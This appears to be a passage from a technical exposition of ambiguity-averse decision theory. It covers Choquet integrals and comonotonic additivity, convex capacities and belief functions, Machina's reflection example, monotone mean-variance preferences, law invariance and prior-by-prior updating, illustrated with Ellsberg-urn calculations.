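| Saver | Candidate chances | Aversion parameter | Range of chances in C | Share of wealth saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
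| Ann | 0.25 and 0.75 | 2 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Bob | 0.25 and 0.75 | 3 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Chloe | 0.28 and 0.72 | 3 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.65 |

Ghirardato and Siniscalchi conclude that Bob perceives more ambiguity than Ann, so Ann and Chloe are the only pair who differ only in attitude. If the candidates are what a person perceives, then Ann and Bob are the pair who differ only in attitude. The choice between these readings determines what an economist should hold fixed when studying how aversion to ambiguity affects saving.

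To identify the candidates, Klibanoff and colleagues propose an endless series of draws that the person regards as interchangeable. The person can then bet on the long-run frequency of each outcome. A candidate is relevant if the person's choices depend on what happens when the long-run frequencies are close to it. Under mild conditions, if one person is more averse to ambiguity than another, the same candidates are relevant to both.

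Such bets can also distinguish people who value a bet on a single toss equally. Suppose one person follows maxmin and considers two candidate coins, with chances of heads of 0.4 and 0.6. A second person has α = 0.75 and candidates of 0.3 and 0.7. Both value a bet on heads in one toss at 0.4. But a bet that the long-run share of heads will be either 0.4 or 0.6 is worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second.

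This method measures perception better, but only when draws are repeated and interchangeable. A one-off event has no long-run frequencies to bet on, so we have only C. We can use C to identify the comparisons that no hedge can reverse, which helps predict choices. To call C perceived ambiguity, we must also assume something about how the person turns perceptions into choices, such as that they follow maxmin.

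## Comonotonic additivity and Choquet integrals

Expected value is additive for every pair of gambles. If we require additivity only for comonotonic gambles, meaning pairs that never rank two states in opposite orders, we get a larger family of functionals called *Choquet integrals*. A Choquet integral is determined by the weights it gives to events. Some Choquet integrals are worst-case rules over a set of probabilities, but neither family contains the other.

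### Integrating with weights that do not add up

A capacity v gives every event a weight, from 0 for the impossible event to 1 for the sure event, and never gives an event less weight than one it contains. Suppose a gamble f has the payoffs x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Its Choquet integral is

I(f) = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)v(f ≥ x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)v(f ≥ xₙ),

where v(f ≥ x) is the weight of the event that f pays at least x. The lowest payoff is certain, so it counts in full. Each further increase counts in proportion to the weight of the event in which the person receives it. If there are infinitely many payoffs, the sum becomes an ordinary integral.

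*Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics* (Barnett and Ding, 2024) gives a capacity for Ellsberg's urn that reproduces Ellsberg's choices. It assigns 1/3 to red, 1/6 each to black and yellow, 1/2 each to red-or-black and red-or-yellow, and 2/3 to black-or-yellow. Suppose a gamble on this urn pays 1 on red, 3 on black and 2 on yellow.

| Step | Colours that pay at least this much | Weight | Amount added |
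|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | All three | 1 | 1 |
| From 1 to 2 | Black and yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| From 2 to 3 | Black | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The value is 11/6, or about 1.83, which equals 1 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/2. This looks like an expected value with probabilities of 1/3 for red, 1/6 for black and 1/2 for yellow. But if black pays 2 and yellow pays 3, the weights of black and yellow swap. Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, takes the lesson of Ellsberg's paradox to be that an event's weight depends on which events have better outcomes and which have worse.

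Gilboa also explains why we cannot just multiply each payoff by the weight of the event that yields it and add the results. In the urn, a bet of 1 on black-or-yellow would be worth 2/3. If yellow paid 1.01 instead of 1, black and yellow would become separate events, and the value would drop to 1/6 + 1.01/6, or about 0.34, even though the gamble is better. The Choquet integral rises slightly, from 0.667 to 0.668.

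### Schmeidler's theorem

David Schmeidler proved in *Integral representation without additivity* (1986) that a normalised and monotone functional is additive for comonotonic gambles exactly when it is the Choquet integral of a capacity v. The capacity is unique because v(A) must equal the functional's value for a bet that pays 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise.

To derive the formula from the axioms, think of a gamble as a stack of layers.

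1. The bottom layer is the constant x₁. The next pays x₂ − x₁ wherever f pays at least x₂, and so on up to the highest payoff.
2. Each layer covers an event inside the one below it, so it is comonotonic with the sum of the layers below. The value of f is therefore the sum of the values of the layers.
3. Every gamble is comonotonic with itself, so I(2f) = 2I(f), and the same holds for other whole numbers and for fractions. Monotonicity extends this to all positive multiples. A layer of height d on an event A is therefore worth d × v(A), and adding up the layers gives the Choquet integral.
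4. A constant is comonotonic with every gamble, so I is constant additive and therefore continuous. This extends the formula to gambles with infinitely many payoffs.

The proof uses additivity only to combine each new layer with the sum of the layers below it, and the new layer is zero except where that sum is at its maximum. Principi and colleagues note that a 1977 paper by Anger had already characterised the integral by additivity for such pairs alone. This condition is weaker than Schmeidler's, but Principi and colleagues think it never became popular because comonotonicity is more intuitive.

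*Comonotonic Additivity for Choquet Integrals* (Wakker 1989) gives a short proof of the converse, that every Choquet integral is additive for comonotonic gambles. If f and g are comonotonic, then for any two events of the form "f pays at least t" or "g pays at least t", one contains the other. Some probability distribution agrees with the capacity v on all these nested events. The Choquet integrals of f, g and f + g are their expected values under that distribution, so the integral of f + g is the sum of the other two. Three states have six strict rankings, so a Choquet integral on them uses at most six distributions, one for each ranking.

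*Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (Schmeidler, 1989) derives the same functionals from preferences by restricting independence to comonotonic acts. Schmeidler uses lotteries with known odds, and Gilboa gets the same result without them. Gilboa's theorem requires at least three different outcomes, whereas Savage's theorem for ordinary probabilities requires only two.

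### The argument from hedging

The intuitive argument for comonotonic additivity is that comonotonic gambles never move in opposite directions, so neither can hedge the other. For example, a bet on black-or-yellow always wins when a bet on black does. If hedging is the only reason for additivity to fail, the functional should be additive on such pairs.

Principi and colleagues add that comonotonic gambles maximize leverage, because holding both magnifies the swings of each. A person who satisfies the axiom must therefore have no objection to leverage itself. Because a gamble is comonotonic with itself, the axiom also requires that doubling a gamble double its value. This rules out anyone who becomes more cautious as the stakes grow, such as a person with an entropy penalty.

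### Convex capacities and their cores

A capacity is *convex*, or *2-monotone*, if

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B. This means that a state adds at least as much weight to a larger event as to a smaller one. The *core* of a capacity is the set of all distributions p with p(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A. If v is convex, its Choquet integral is the lowest expected value over its core.

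We can prove this when there are finitely many states. Every distribution p in the core gives f an expected value at least as large as its Choquet integral, because E_p(f) has the same formula with p in place of v, and p gives every event at least as much weight as v does. We now construct a p in the core for which the two are equal. We list the states from the highest payoff of f to the lowest, and set each state's probability to the increase in v when that state is added to the set of all earlier states. The expected value of f under p is then its Choquet integral. To show that p is in the core, we build up any event A by adding its states one at a time in the same order. Each state is added to a subset of the states before it in the full list, so by convexity it increases v by at most its probability. Summing these increases gives v(A) ≤ p(A).

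A Choquet integral is a worst-case rule only if its capacity v is convex. The bets on A and B together have the same payoffs as the bets on A ∪ B and A ∩ B together. The bets on A ∪ B and A ∩ B are comonotonic, so their sum is worth v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B). Worst-case rules are superadditive, so this value must be at least v(A) + v(B), which is the definition of convexity.

Barnett and Ding's capacity for the urn is convex. In its core, red has probability 1/3 and black can have any probability from 1/6 to 1/2. The functional W is also a Choquet integral. Its capacity gives weight 0 to black and to yellow, and the core contains every split of the 60 unknown balls between those two colors.

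Suppose a capacity v on two states, a and b, is not convex, with v(a) = v(b) = 0.6. A bet that pays 1 in state a and a bet that pays 1 in state b are each worth 0.6, so their separate values sum to 1.2. Together they pay exactly 1 in either state and are worth only 1, so superadditivity fails. The core is empty because no distribution gives both states a probability of at least 0.6. The Choquet integral here is the highest expectation over all distributions in which the probability of a is between 0.4 and 0.6.

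Other Choquet integrals mix caution and optimism. If C is the core of a convex capacity, α-maxmin over C is a weighted average of two Choquet integrals, one using the lowest probability that C gives each event and the other using the highest. This average is also a Choquet integral. For the α-maxmin person with the ten-colour urn, its capacity gives k colours a weight of 0.08k + 0.08 when k is between 1 and 9. Value at Risk, with its sign reversed, is a Choquet integral too. At the 5% level, an event has weight 1 if its probability is at least 95%, and weight 0 otherwise.

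All these functionals are constant additive, so none of them describes people who avoid ambiguity in gains but seek it in losses. Tversky and Kahneman's *cumulative prospect theory* allows this by using one Choquet integral for gains and another, taken in the opposite direction, for losses. Suppose red and black have weight 0.4 each. A bet that wins 1 on red is then worth 0.4, less than a known 50% chance of winning 1. If the same weights apply to losses, a bet that loses 1 on black is worth −0.4, better than a known 50% chance of losing 1. In this theory, comonotonic additivity holds only when both gambles are gains or both are losses.

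### Equal likelihood without a probability

Some worst-case rules are not Choquet integrals. Suppose there are three states, and a person judges only that states 1 and 3 are equally likely. The set C contains every distribution that gives states 1 and 3 the same probability p, from 0 to 1/2, and state 2 probability 1 − 2p.

To get a Choquet integral, let v(A) be the lowest probability of A over C. Then v equals 1/2 on {1, 2} and {2, 3}, 1 on the sure event, and 0 on every other event.

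| Gamble | Expected value | Lowest expected value | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | p | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 − p | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last gamble is the sum of the first two, and it has expected value 1 under every distribution in C. The person has no reason to value it at less than 1, but comonotonic additivity requires a value of 1/2.

The table also shows a gap in the argument from hedging. The gambles (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are comonotonic, yet they hedge each other perfectly, since the first does well if p is high and the second does well if p is low. Comonotonic gambles can't make up for each other's low payoffs in a given state, but they can make up for each other's low expected values under a given distribution. Someone who is unsure about the distribution cares about both.

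The capacity in this example is convex, but its core is larger than C. The core contains (0, 1/2, 1/2), under which (2, 1, 0) has expected value 1/2. The lowest probabilities of events do not imply that states 1 and 3 are equally likely.

A different capacity does not solve the problem. Consider a gamble that pays 1 on an event A, −1 on a disjoint event B and 0 elsewhere. For any convex capacity, its Choquet integral is the lowest probability of A minus the highest probability of B. Judging A at least as likely as B means valuing the gamble at 0 or more, so a cautious Choquet reasoner can make this judgement only if the lowest probability of A is at least the highest probability of B. Judging A and B equally likely requires this in both directions, so both events must have the same exact probability. With three states, judging states 1 and 3 equally likely therefore also fixes the probability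 of state 2, which leaves a single distribution.

*n-Monotone Exact Functionals* (De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda, 2008) gives a similar example based on a one-sided judgement. The person states only that they would pay 1 for the gamble (0, 1, 2), which means they judge the third state at least as likely as the first. The lowest expected value is again 1, and the Choquet integral is 1/2. Comparisons of likelihood are among the simplest things a person can know about an uncertain situation, so this is a serious limitation of Choquet integrals.

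### Belief functions and n-monotonicity

Convexity limits how the weights of two events can combine. *n-monotonicity* extends the condition to any number of events up to n. For three events, it requires

v(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(A ∩ B) − v(A ∩ C) − v(B ∩ C) + v(A ∩ B ∩ C).

An ordinary probability distribution satisfies this with equality, by the inclusion–exclusion formula. Capacities that are n-monotone for every n are called *completely monotone*, or *belief functions*.

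With finitely many states, a belief function v divides a total mass of 1 among events, including events with several states, and v(A) is the total mass on events inside A. The mass on an event represents evidence that the event happens, but not about which of its states is the true one. The Choquet integral of a gamble is the sum of each event's mass times the gamble's lowest payoff in that event. For the urn, a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black-or-yellow gives r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y), which is W.

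Some convex capacities are not belief functions. The lowest probabilities over a set of three distributions from Persiau and colleagues form one such capacity. Each distribution excludes a different outcome and gives the other two probability 1/2, so the lowest probability is 0 for every single outcome and 1/2 for every pair. A belief function would have to satisfy an inequality for the three pairs that here requires 1 ≥ 3/2. Each pair would need a mass of 1/2, leaving −1/2 for the event with all three outcomes. The worst-case rule is still easy to compute because it averages the two lowest payoffs.

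De Cooman and colleagues apply the same idea directly to functionals, with the statewise maximum and minimum of gambles in place of unions and intersections. A functional is 2-monotone if it is monotone and

I(max(f, g)) + I(min(f, g)) ≥ I(f) + I(g).

They prove that a lower expectation with this property is a Choquet integral, and that the Choquet integral of an n-monotone capacity is itself n-monotone. The worst-case rules that are Choquet integrals are therefore exactly the 2-monotone ones. The equal-likelihood rule is not 2-monotone. Let f be (2, 1, 0) and g the constant 1, each worth 1. Their maximum (2, 1, 1) is worth 1 and their minimum (1, 1, 0) is worth 1/2, for a total of 1.5, but 2-monotonicity requires at least 2, the total for f and g.

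We can't see the failure by looking only at events. The lowest probabilities in the equal-likelihood example form a belief function, with mass 1/2 on {1, 2} and 1/2 on {2, 3}. To check whether a set of probabilities gives a Choquet integral, we have to look at gambles with at least three different payoffs.

### Additivity for gambles that vary oppositely

Two gambles are anticomonotonic if they never rank two states in the same order. For monotone functionals, additivity for such pairs already implies additivity for all pairs, as we saw when deriving a single probability. So unlike comonotonic additivity, it doesn't give a new family of functionals. Principi and colleagues had at first guessed that restricting independence to anticomonotonic pairs would lead back to Choquet integrals, and they write that the result surprised them.

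Several classical theorems also need their axioms only for anticomonotonic pairs. If independence holds for anticomonotonic acts, it holds for all acts, and the person maximizes expected utility. De Finetti's argument for subjective probability needs additivity only for such pairs, as does the pricing theorem of finance, which derives probabilities from the absence of arbitrage. Anyone who wants to defend or test a single probability can therefore concentrate on the pairs that offer the most hedging, such as a bet on black and a bet on red-or-yellow.

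Restricting uncertainty aversion to anticomonotonic gambles does lead to new functionals, because uncertainty aversion gives an inequality instead of an equation. For Choquet integrals, weakly preferring mixtures of equally good anticomonotonic gambles to the gambles themselves is equivalent to the convexity inequality for pairs of events that are disjoint or that together cover every state.

For example, suppose there are four states, and an event has weight 1/2 if it contains {1, 2} or {2, 3} but not every state. The sure event has weight 1, and all other events have weight 0. The bets on {1, 2} and on {2, 3} are each worth 1/2. Their even mixture pays (1/2, 1, 1/2, 0) and is worth only 1/4. The person dislikes this mixture, in which the two bets only partly hedge each other, but likes every mixture of two equally good gambles whose payoffs move in opposite directions.

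### Machina's reflection example

Ellsberg's bets have only two payoffs. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms* (Machina 2009) uses bets with three payoffs to raise a problem for Choquet integrals similar to the one Ellsberg raised for expected utility. In the reflection example, half the balls in an urn are numbered 1 or 2 and half are numbered 3 or 4, but the proportions within each half are unknown. *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences* (Siniscalchi 2008) lists the payoffs.

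| Bet | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| f₂ | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| f₃ | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| f₄ | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Bets f₄ and f₃ have the payoffs of f₁ and f₂, respectively, in reverse order. What the person knows about the urn is the same in either order, so f₁ and f₄ should be equally good, as should f₂ and f₃. Someone who prefers f₂ to f₁ should therefore prefer f₃ to f₄.

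Choquet integrals do not allow this pair of preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, $8,000 have utility 1, and $4,000 have a utility h in between. The values are

- f₁: h × v(1, 2, 3) + (1 − h) × v(2)
- f₂: h × v(1, 2, 3) + (1 − h) × v(3)
- f₃: h × v(2, 3, 4) + (1 − h) × v(2)
- f₄: h × v(2, 3, 4) + (1 − h) × v(3)

Preferring f₂ to f₁ requires v(3) > v(2), while preferring f₃ to f₄ requires v(2) > v(3), so no capacity, convex or not, allows both preferences for any h. A Choquet reasoner who respects the symmetry must give balls 2 and 3 the same weight and be indifferent among all four bets.

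*Betting on Machina's reflection example* (L'Haridon and Placido, 2010) tested these bets in an experiment. Over 70% of the subjects violated *tail-separability*, the property of Choquet integrals that makes the ranking of f₁ and f₂ agree with that of f₃ and f₄. According to Siniscalchi, the most common pattern was the one Machina had suggested, f₂ over f₁ and f₃ over f₄. The property is easy to violate, because anyone who respects the symmetry does so by strictly preferring either f₁ or f₂ to the other. But the symmetry is hard to reject, and a model that requires indifference between f₁ and f₂ does not describe most of the subjects.

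Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido (2011), in *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes*, showed that Machina's examples also contradict maxmin, variational preferences, α-maxmin and the smooth ambiguity model. In the reflection example, the contradiction comes from uncertainty aversion. Under any distribution that gives balls 1 and 2 a combined probability of 1/2, the expected value of f₁ is h times that of f₂ plus 1 − h times that of f₃. The expected value of f₄ is the same mixture with the weights exchanged. If a person's valuation depends only on expected values under such distributions and is quasi-concave, f₁ and f₄ are each worth at least as much as the worse of f₂ and f₃. The person therefore cannot prefer both f₂ to f₁ and f₃ to f₄, and can have neither preference if f₂ and f₃ are equally good.

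This covers maxmin, penalties and smooth ambiguity with a concave φ, as long as the person accepts the known odds of 1/2. The α-maxmin rule is not quasi-concave in general, but if its set of probabilities has the same symmetries as the urn, it allows the pattern only when α is below 1/2. A person with such an α would also tend to prefer the unknown odds in Ellsberg's bets.

Siniscalchi's own model, *vector expected utility*, does allow the pattern. It starts from the expected value under one distribution and subtracts an adjustment for each source of ambiguity. In this example, one source is the split between balls 1 and 2, and the other is the split between balls 3 and 4. If the four payoffs have utilities u₁ to u₄, the value is

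(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/4 − w((u₁ − u₂)/4)/2 − w((u₃ − u₄)/4)/2,

where w(t) = √(1 + |t|) − 1. Let the three prizes have utilities 0, 2 and 4. All four bets then have an expected value of 2. Bet f₁ is exposed to both sources and is worth 1.775. Bet f₂ has twice as much exposure to the second source but none to the first, and is worth 1.793. Since w rises more and more slowly, one large exposure costs less than two small ones.

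This person likes every complete hedge of equally good bets but not every partial one, so they are averse to ambiguity in a weaker sense than Schmeidler's. The common pattern is consistent with the model but does not follow from it, since the person is indifferent when w(t) = |t| and has the reverse preferences when w rises faster and faster.

Most ambiguity models predict indifference in a later example of Machina's. Chen and Schonger (2016), in *Testing axiomatizations of ambiguity aversion*, ran three experiments on it and found that subjects were not indifferent. They also show that independence is enough to imply indifference in this example, which explains why so many models predict it.

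## Monotonicity, continuity and dependence on one distribution

Almost every functional so far has been monotone, so a gamble that pays at least as much as another in every state is never worth less. One of the most widely used rules in finance breaks this axiom. *Mean-variance* preferences, which go back to Harry Markowitz's work on portfolios in 1952, value a gamble at its expected value minus a multiple of its variance. With a multiple of one half, the functional is

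M(f) = E_q(f) − Var_q(f)/2,

where q is a fixed probability distribution. M is normalised, constant additive and concave. But, as we saw earlier, it values a fair coin that pays 0 or 10 at −7.5, which is less than a sure 0, although the coin never pays less than that.

The problem also arises at modest stakes. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) compares two gambles on four equally likely states. The first pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second pays 1, 2, 3 or 5 in the same states. The second is plainly better, but M is lower for it, at 1.656 against 1.875, because raising the top payoff adds 0.25 to the mean and 0.47 to half the variance.

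### Negative weights and a repair

Ball's derivation of the penalty uses monotonicity only to show that the linear function touching I at a gamble gives no event a negative value. Without monotonicity, the linear function is the integral under a *signed measure*, whose weights add up to 1 but may be negative. The functional is then the minimum of m(f) + c(m) over signed measures m.

For M, the penalty c(m) is again half the expected squared deviation of m(s)/q(s) from 1, and the minimum gives state s the weight

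q(s) × [1 − (f(s) − E_q(f))].

If the coin pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, the weights are −2 on heads and 3 on tails. The integral of the gamble is −20, and adding the penalty of 12.5 gives −7.5. Because the weight on heads is negative, a higher prize on heads makes the gamble worse.

The weights are all non-negative exactly when no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1, and M is monotone on the gambles that meet this condition. To get a functional that is monotone on all gambles, we keep the penalty but take the minimum over probability distributions only. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that the result is the smallest monotone functional that agrees with M wherever M is monotone. It is also the closest of these functionals to M.

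The repaired value of a gamble is M's value after we cap its high payoffs. For the coin that pays 0 or 10, the cap is 2, because 2 exceeds the capped coin's mean of 1 by exactly 1. M's value for the capped coin is 0.5. No monotone extension of M could give a lower value, because the original coin always pays at least as much as the capped one.

Maccheroni and colleagues show how the repair changes an investor's choices. The investor can invest in one safe asset and one risky asset with five possible returns, the highest of which has probability 0.1. Their example raises only the highest return. The table gives the amount invested in the risky asset as a multiple of wealth.

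| Highest gross return | Mean-variance investor | Monotone investor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.083 | 2.083 |
| 1.10 | 1.357 | 1.838 |
| 1.20 | 0.675 | 1.838 |
| 3.00 | 0.057 | 1.838 |

The mean-variance investor responds to the asset's improvement by selling almost all of it, while the monotone investor sells a little and then stops responding. The monotone criterion has a drawback too, because it ignores any part of a payoff above the ceiling. It still values a coin that pays 0 or 1,000 at 0.5, so it satisfies monotonicity but does not reflect a large improvement.

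### A mean and an adjustment

*Mean-Dispersion Preferences and Constant Absolute Uncertainty Aversion* gives axioms for a wider class of functionals, of the form μ − ρ(d). Here μ is the mean of the gamble under a given distribution, d lists the deviations from that mean in each state, and ρ measures aversion to dispersion. Any constant additive functional can take this form. If f = μ + d, then I(f) = μ + I(d), so we can set ρ(d) = −I(d). The form therefore says little until we restrict ρ. For W on Ellsberg's urn, with equal probabilities for the three colours, it gives

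W(r, b, y) = (r + b + y)/3 − |b − y|/3.

In vector expected utility, the model that allowed Machina's reflection pattern, the adjustment must be the same for a gamble f and its mirror image, which pays k − f for some constant k (Siniscalchi 2007, *Vector Expected Utility and Attitudes toward Variation*). The adjustments then cancel when a person compares the two, so such comparisons reveal the baseline distribution. The baseline expectation is halfway between the buying price and the selling price. For the black bet, W gives a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 2/3, so the baseline probability of black is 1/3.

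A worst-case rule has such a baseline only if its set of probabilities is symmetric around some distribution. The lowest-payoff rule on three states has no baseline. Its buying and selling prices for a bet on any one state are 0 and 1, so each state would have baseline probability 1/2, and the three would add up to 3/2 instead of 1.

Neither form guarantees monotonicity. Siniscalchi shows that if the adjustment is concave and positively homogeneous, the functional is monotone exactly when a bet of 1 on any event has a value of at least 0. W only just meets this condition, because the adjustment for the black bet is 1/3, which equals the bet's mean. An adjustment of ε standard deviations meets the condition if every state has a probability of at least ε²/(1 + ε²), which is 0.1 when ε = 1/3. When there are infinitely many states, no positive ε meets the condition, because some events are too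 unlikely.

The *Gini mean difference*, the expected gap between two independent draws of the payoff, avoids this problem. The mean minus half this gap is the expected value of the lower draw, which cannot fall when a payoff is raised. Subtracting a smaller share of the gap gives a weighted average of this value and the mean, which is also monotone.

### Continuity and infinitely many states

Monotonicity and constant additivity together imply continuity, so it needs no separate axiom. As shown earlier, if two gambles differ by at most d in every state, their values also differ by at most d. A functional with this property is *1-Lipschitz*.

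Both axioms matter here. M is constant additive but not monotone, and its value for a coin that pays 0 or t is t/2 − t²/8, which falls ever faster as t grows. Conversely, the functional

I(f) = (1 − exp(−E_q(f)))/(1 − exp(−1))

is normalised, monotone and concave but not constant additive. When losses are large, a small improvement can raise its value by any multiple of the improvement. Infra-Bayesianism, which doesn't assume constant additivity, has to require a bound on this multiple. The bound limits the mass of the measures that represent the functional.

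Another kind of continuity concerns events that shrink to nothing. Let the states be the natural numbers, and let I(f) be the lower limit of f(n) as n grows, the lowest level that the payoffs keep approaching however far out we go. This functional satisfies all five conditions of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, so it is a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions. But it gives a bet on "the number exceeds k" the value 1 for every k, even though these events shrink to nothing as k grows. Every distribution in the set therefore gives each single number probability 0 and all the numbers together probability 1. Such distributions are finitely additive but not *countably additive*, because countable additivity would require the probabilities of the single numbers to sum to 1.

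The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed an axiom, *monotone continuity*, that excludes this. Take payoffs x > y > z and a sequence of events, each inside the one before, with no state common to all of them. For some event far enough along the sequence, the axiom makes two demands:

- A gamble that pays z on the event and x elsewhere is better than a sure y.
- A sure y is better than a gamble that pays x on the event and z elsewhere.

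Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and colleagues (2005), in *Monotone continuous multiple priors*, show that for maxmin preferences this axiom corresponds to the set C being weakly compact and having only countably additive members. The axiom's first demand explains why C must be weakly compact. Under maxmin, the gamble is worth x − (x − z)P, where P is the highest probability that C gives the event. This value eventually exceeds each y below x only if P shrinks to 0 along the sequence. Countable additivity of each member does not guarantee that. For example, the set of all countably additive distributions on the natural numbers contains, for every k, one that gives probability 1 to the numbers above k, so P stays at 1.

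Infra-Bayesianism requires all the distributions in a crisp infradistribution to place nearly all of their probability on the same compact set, a condition called *compact almost-support*. On the natural numbers, this is equivalent to monotone continuity. On the interval from 0 to 1 it is weaker. The whole interval is compact, so the condition allows complete ignorance about a point in it. Monotone continuity forbids that ignorance, because the events "above 0 but below 1/k" shrink to the empty set as k grows, while their highest probability stays at 1. Infra-Bayesianism avoids the conflict by valuing only continuous gambles, which excludes bets on these events.

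No finite list of choices can violate monotone continuity, because the event it requires may always come later in the sequence. The axiom is therefore hard to defend as a description of behaviour. The case for it is mathematical, since it lets us use the standard tools for limits and conditional probabilities.

### Depending only on the distribution

A functional is *law invariant* if, for some reference distribution q, any two gambles with the same distribution of payoffs under q have the same value. Economists call preferences of this kind *probabilistically sophisticated*. M and the entropy penalty around a best guess q are both law invariant.

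Law invariance under a probability q conflicts with Ellsberg's choices. If we add a spinner to the urn, we can divide any event into parts of any smaller probability. If q(red) were at most q(black), some part of black would have the same probability as red. A bet on that part would be worth as much as the red bet, so by monotonicity the black bet would be worth at least as much. Preferring red to black therefore requires q(red) > q(black). By the same reasoning, preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires q(black) > q(red).

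A law-invariant functional can still be a worst case over many distributions. Let q be *atomless*, meaning that any event can be split into events of any smaller probability, as with the spinner, and let C contain the distributions that give no event more than twice its probability under q. The lowest expected value over C is the average payoff in the worse half of cases. A person who follows this rule assigns value 0 to a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and to the same bet on any other event with probability 1/2 under q. They are therefore cautious but show no preference for known odds.

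Marinacci (2002), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors*, asked when this combination is possible. According to Strzalecki (2011), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences*, Marinacci's answer was that if all the distributions in C agree on the probability of even one event, and that probability is neither 0 nor 1, then a law-invariant maxmin person simply maximizes expected utility. The result also holds for α-maxmin. For countably additive distributions, the argument in Strzalecki's proof runs as follows. Let A be the event they agree on, with q(A) at most 1/2. (If it is larger, use the complement.)

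1. Because of law invariance, C contains every rearrangement of each of its members p. A rearrangement moves p's weights to other states but keeps the distribution of the ratio of p to q.
2. Let E be any event with q(E) = q(A). Some rearrangement of p gives A the probability that p gives E. All members of C agree on A, so p(E) = p(A).
3. Take two disjoint events that are equally likely under q and less likely than A. Add the same third event to both, so that each union is as likely as A. By step 2, p gives the unions equal probability, so it gives the original two events equal probability.
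4. Divide the states into n events that are equally likely under q. By step 3, p gives each of them probability 1/n. As n grows, this fixes p on every event, so p = q.

In the worse-half rule, no event has the same probability under all the distributions. An event with probability 1/2 under q can have any probability from 0 to 1 under the others.

Strzalecki extends the theorem to penalties, assuming unbounded utility and countably additive distributions. The extension holds if, at each penalty level, all distributions with that penalty assign the same probability to some event, which may differ between levels. Strzalecki also restates the condition in terms of choices, as the existence of an uncertain event such that bets on it satisfy independence. The theorem does not apply to the entropy penalty because no event meets this condition.

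The theorems limit what behaviour sets and penalties can describe. People violate independence even when they know all the odds, as in the paradox Maurice Allais described in 1953. A law-invariant set or penalty can describe some of this behaviour, but only for someone who violates independence in bets on every uncertain event.

### When the functional collapses to the mean

Liebrich (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on the Collapse to the Mean for Law-Invariant Functionals*, gives general conditions that need neither concavity nor monotonicity. A gamble g is a *spread* of f if they have the same mean under q and E_q[u(g)] ≥ E_q[u(f)] for every convex function u. Suppose that q is atomless and that I has three properties:

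- It is normalised and constant additive.
- It never gives a spread of f a higher value than f. This implies law invariance, because two gambles with the same distribution are spreads of each other.
- It is upper semicontinuous, so its value never drops suddenly at a limit. On bounded gambles, monotonicity and constant additivity guarantee this.

The following statements are then equivalent:

- I(f) = E_q(f) for every gamble f.
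- Some non-constant gamble z with mean 0 has I(tz) ≥ 0 for every t ≥ 0.
- For some non-constant gamble z and some number a, I(tz) = ta for every t, positive or negative.

The second statement implies the first because a large enough multiple of z is riskier than any given gamble. Let f have mean c and finitely many payoffs, and let z also have finitely many. For large t, the gamble c + tz is a spread of f, so I(f) ≥ I(c + tz) = c + I(tz) ≥ c. But f is a spread of the constant c, so I(f) ≤ c. Hence I(f) = c, and a limiting argument covers all other gambles. So a person whose I is law-invariant, who dislikes spreads and does not simply take the mean, must reject each non-constant fair bet at some stake.

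Without constant additivity, I can be a non-linear function of the mean, such as its cube. Liebrich proves that I depends only on the mean exactly when, for each constant c, there is a non-constant gamble z with mean 0 such that I(c + tz) ≥ I(c) for every t ≥ 0. The gamble z may depend on c.

The dislike of spreads is essential. The median payoff under q is law invariant, monotone and constant additive, and if z is uniform between −1 and 1, the median of tz is 0 for every t. But the median lacks this dislike of spreads, and it is not the mean. A gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise has a median of 10, above its mean of 6.

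W shows the same conflict. It assigns 0 to the gamble that pays 2 on red and −1 on black or yellow, and to every positive or negative multiple of that gamble. Someone who accepts the known odds of red in this way and is averse to spreads under some q must value every gamble at its mean. W can penalize the black bet only because it is not law invariant.

The first results of this kind, from 2004 and 2005, concerned insurance. Some actuaries had proposed pricing claims with law-invariant Choquet integrals, which add a safety margin to the expected loss. As Liebrich recounts, critics pointed out that if at least one uncertain payoff trades without friction, meaning at the same price for buyers and sellers in any quantity, the only such pricing rule is the expected value, which includes no margin.

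## Which axioms survive learning from evidence

Each functional so far assigns values to gambles at a single moment. When a person learns something about the state, the functional has to change, and the new one may not satisfy the same axioms.

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn. You will receive 1 if it is yellow. If it isn't, you will be told so and can then bet on red or black. Planning to bet on red amounts to betting on red or yellow, which the functional W values at 1/3. Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black or yellow, which W values at 2/3, so you plan to bet on black. You then learn that the ball is not yellow.

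### Conditioning each distribution separately

The most common way to update a set of probabilities is *prior-by-prior* conditioning, which applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. If black had probability b, red now has probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1 when b = 0 to 1/3 when b = 2/3. The red bet is therefore worth 1/3 and the black bet 0, so you now prefer red and abandon your plan. This reversal is called *dynamic inconsistency*, because you learned only that yellow was ruled out, and both plans paid the same on yellow.

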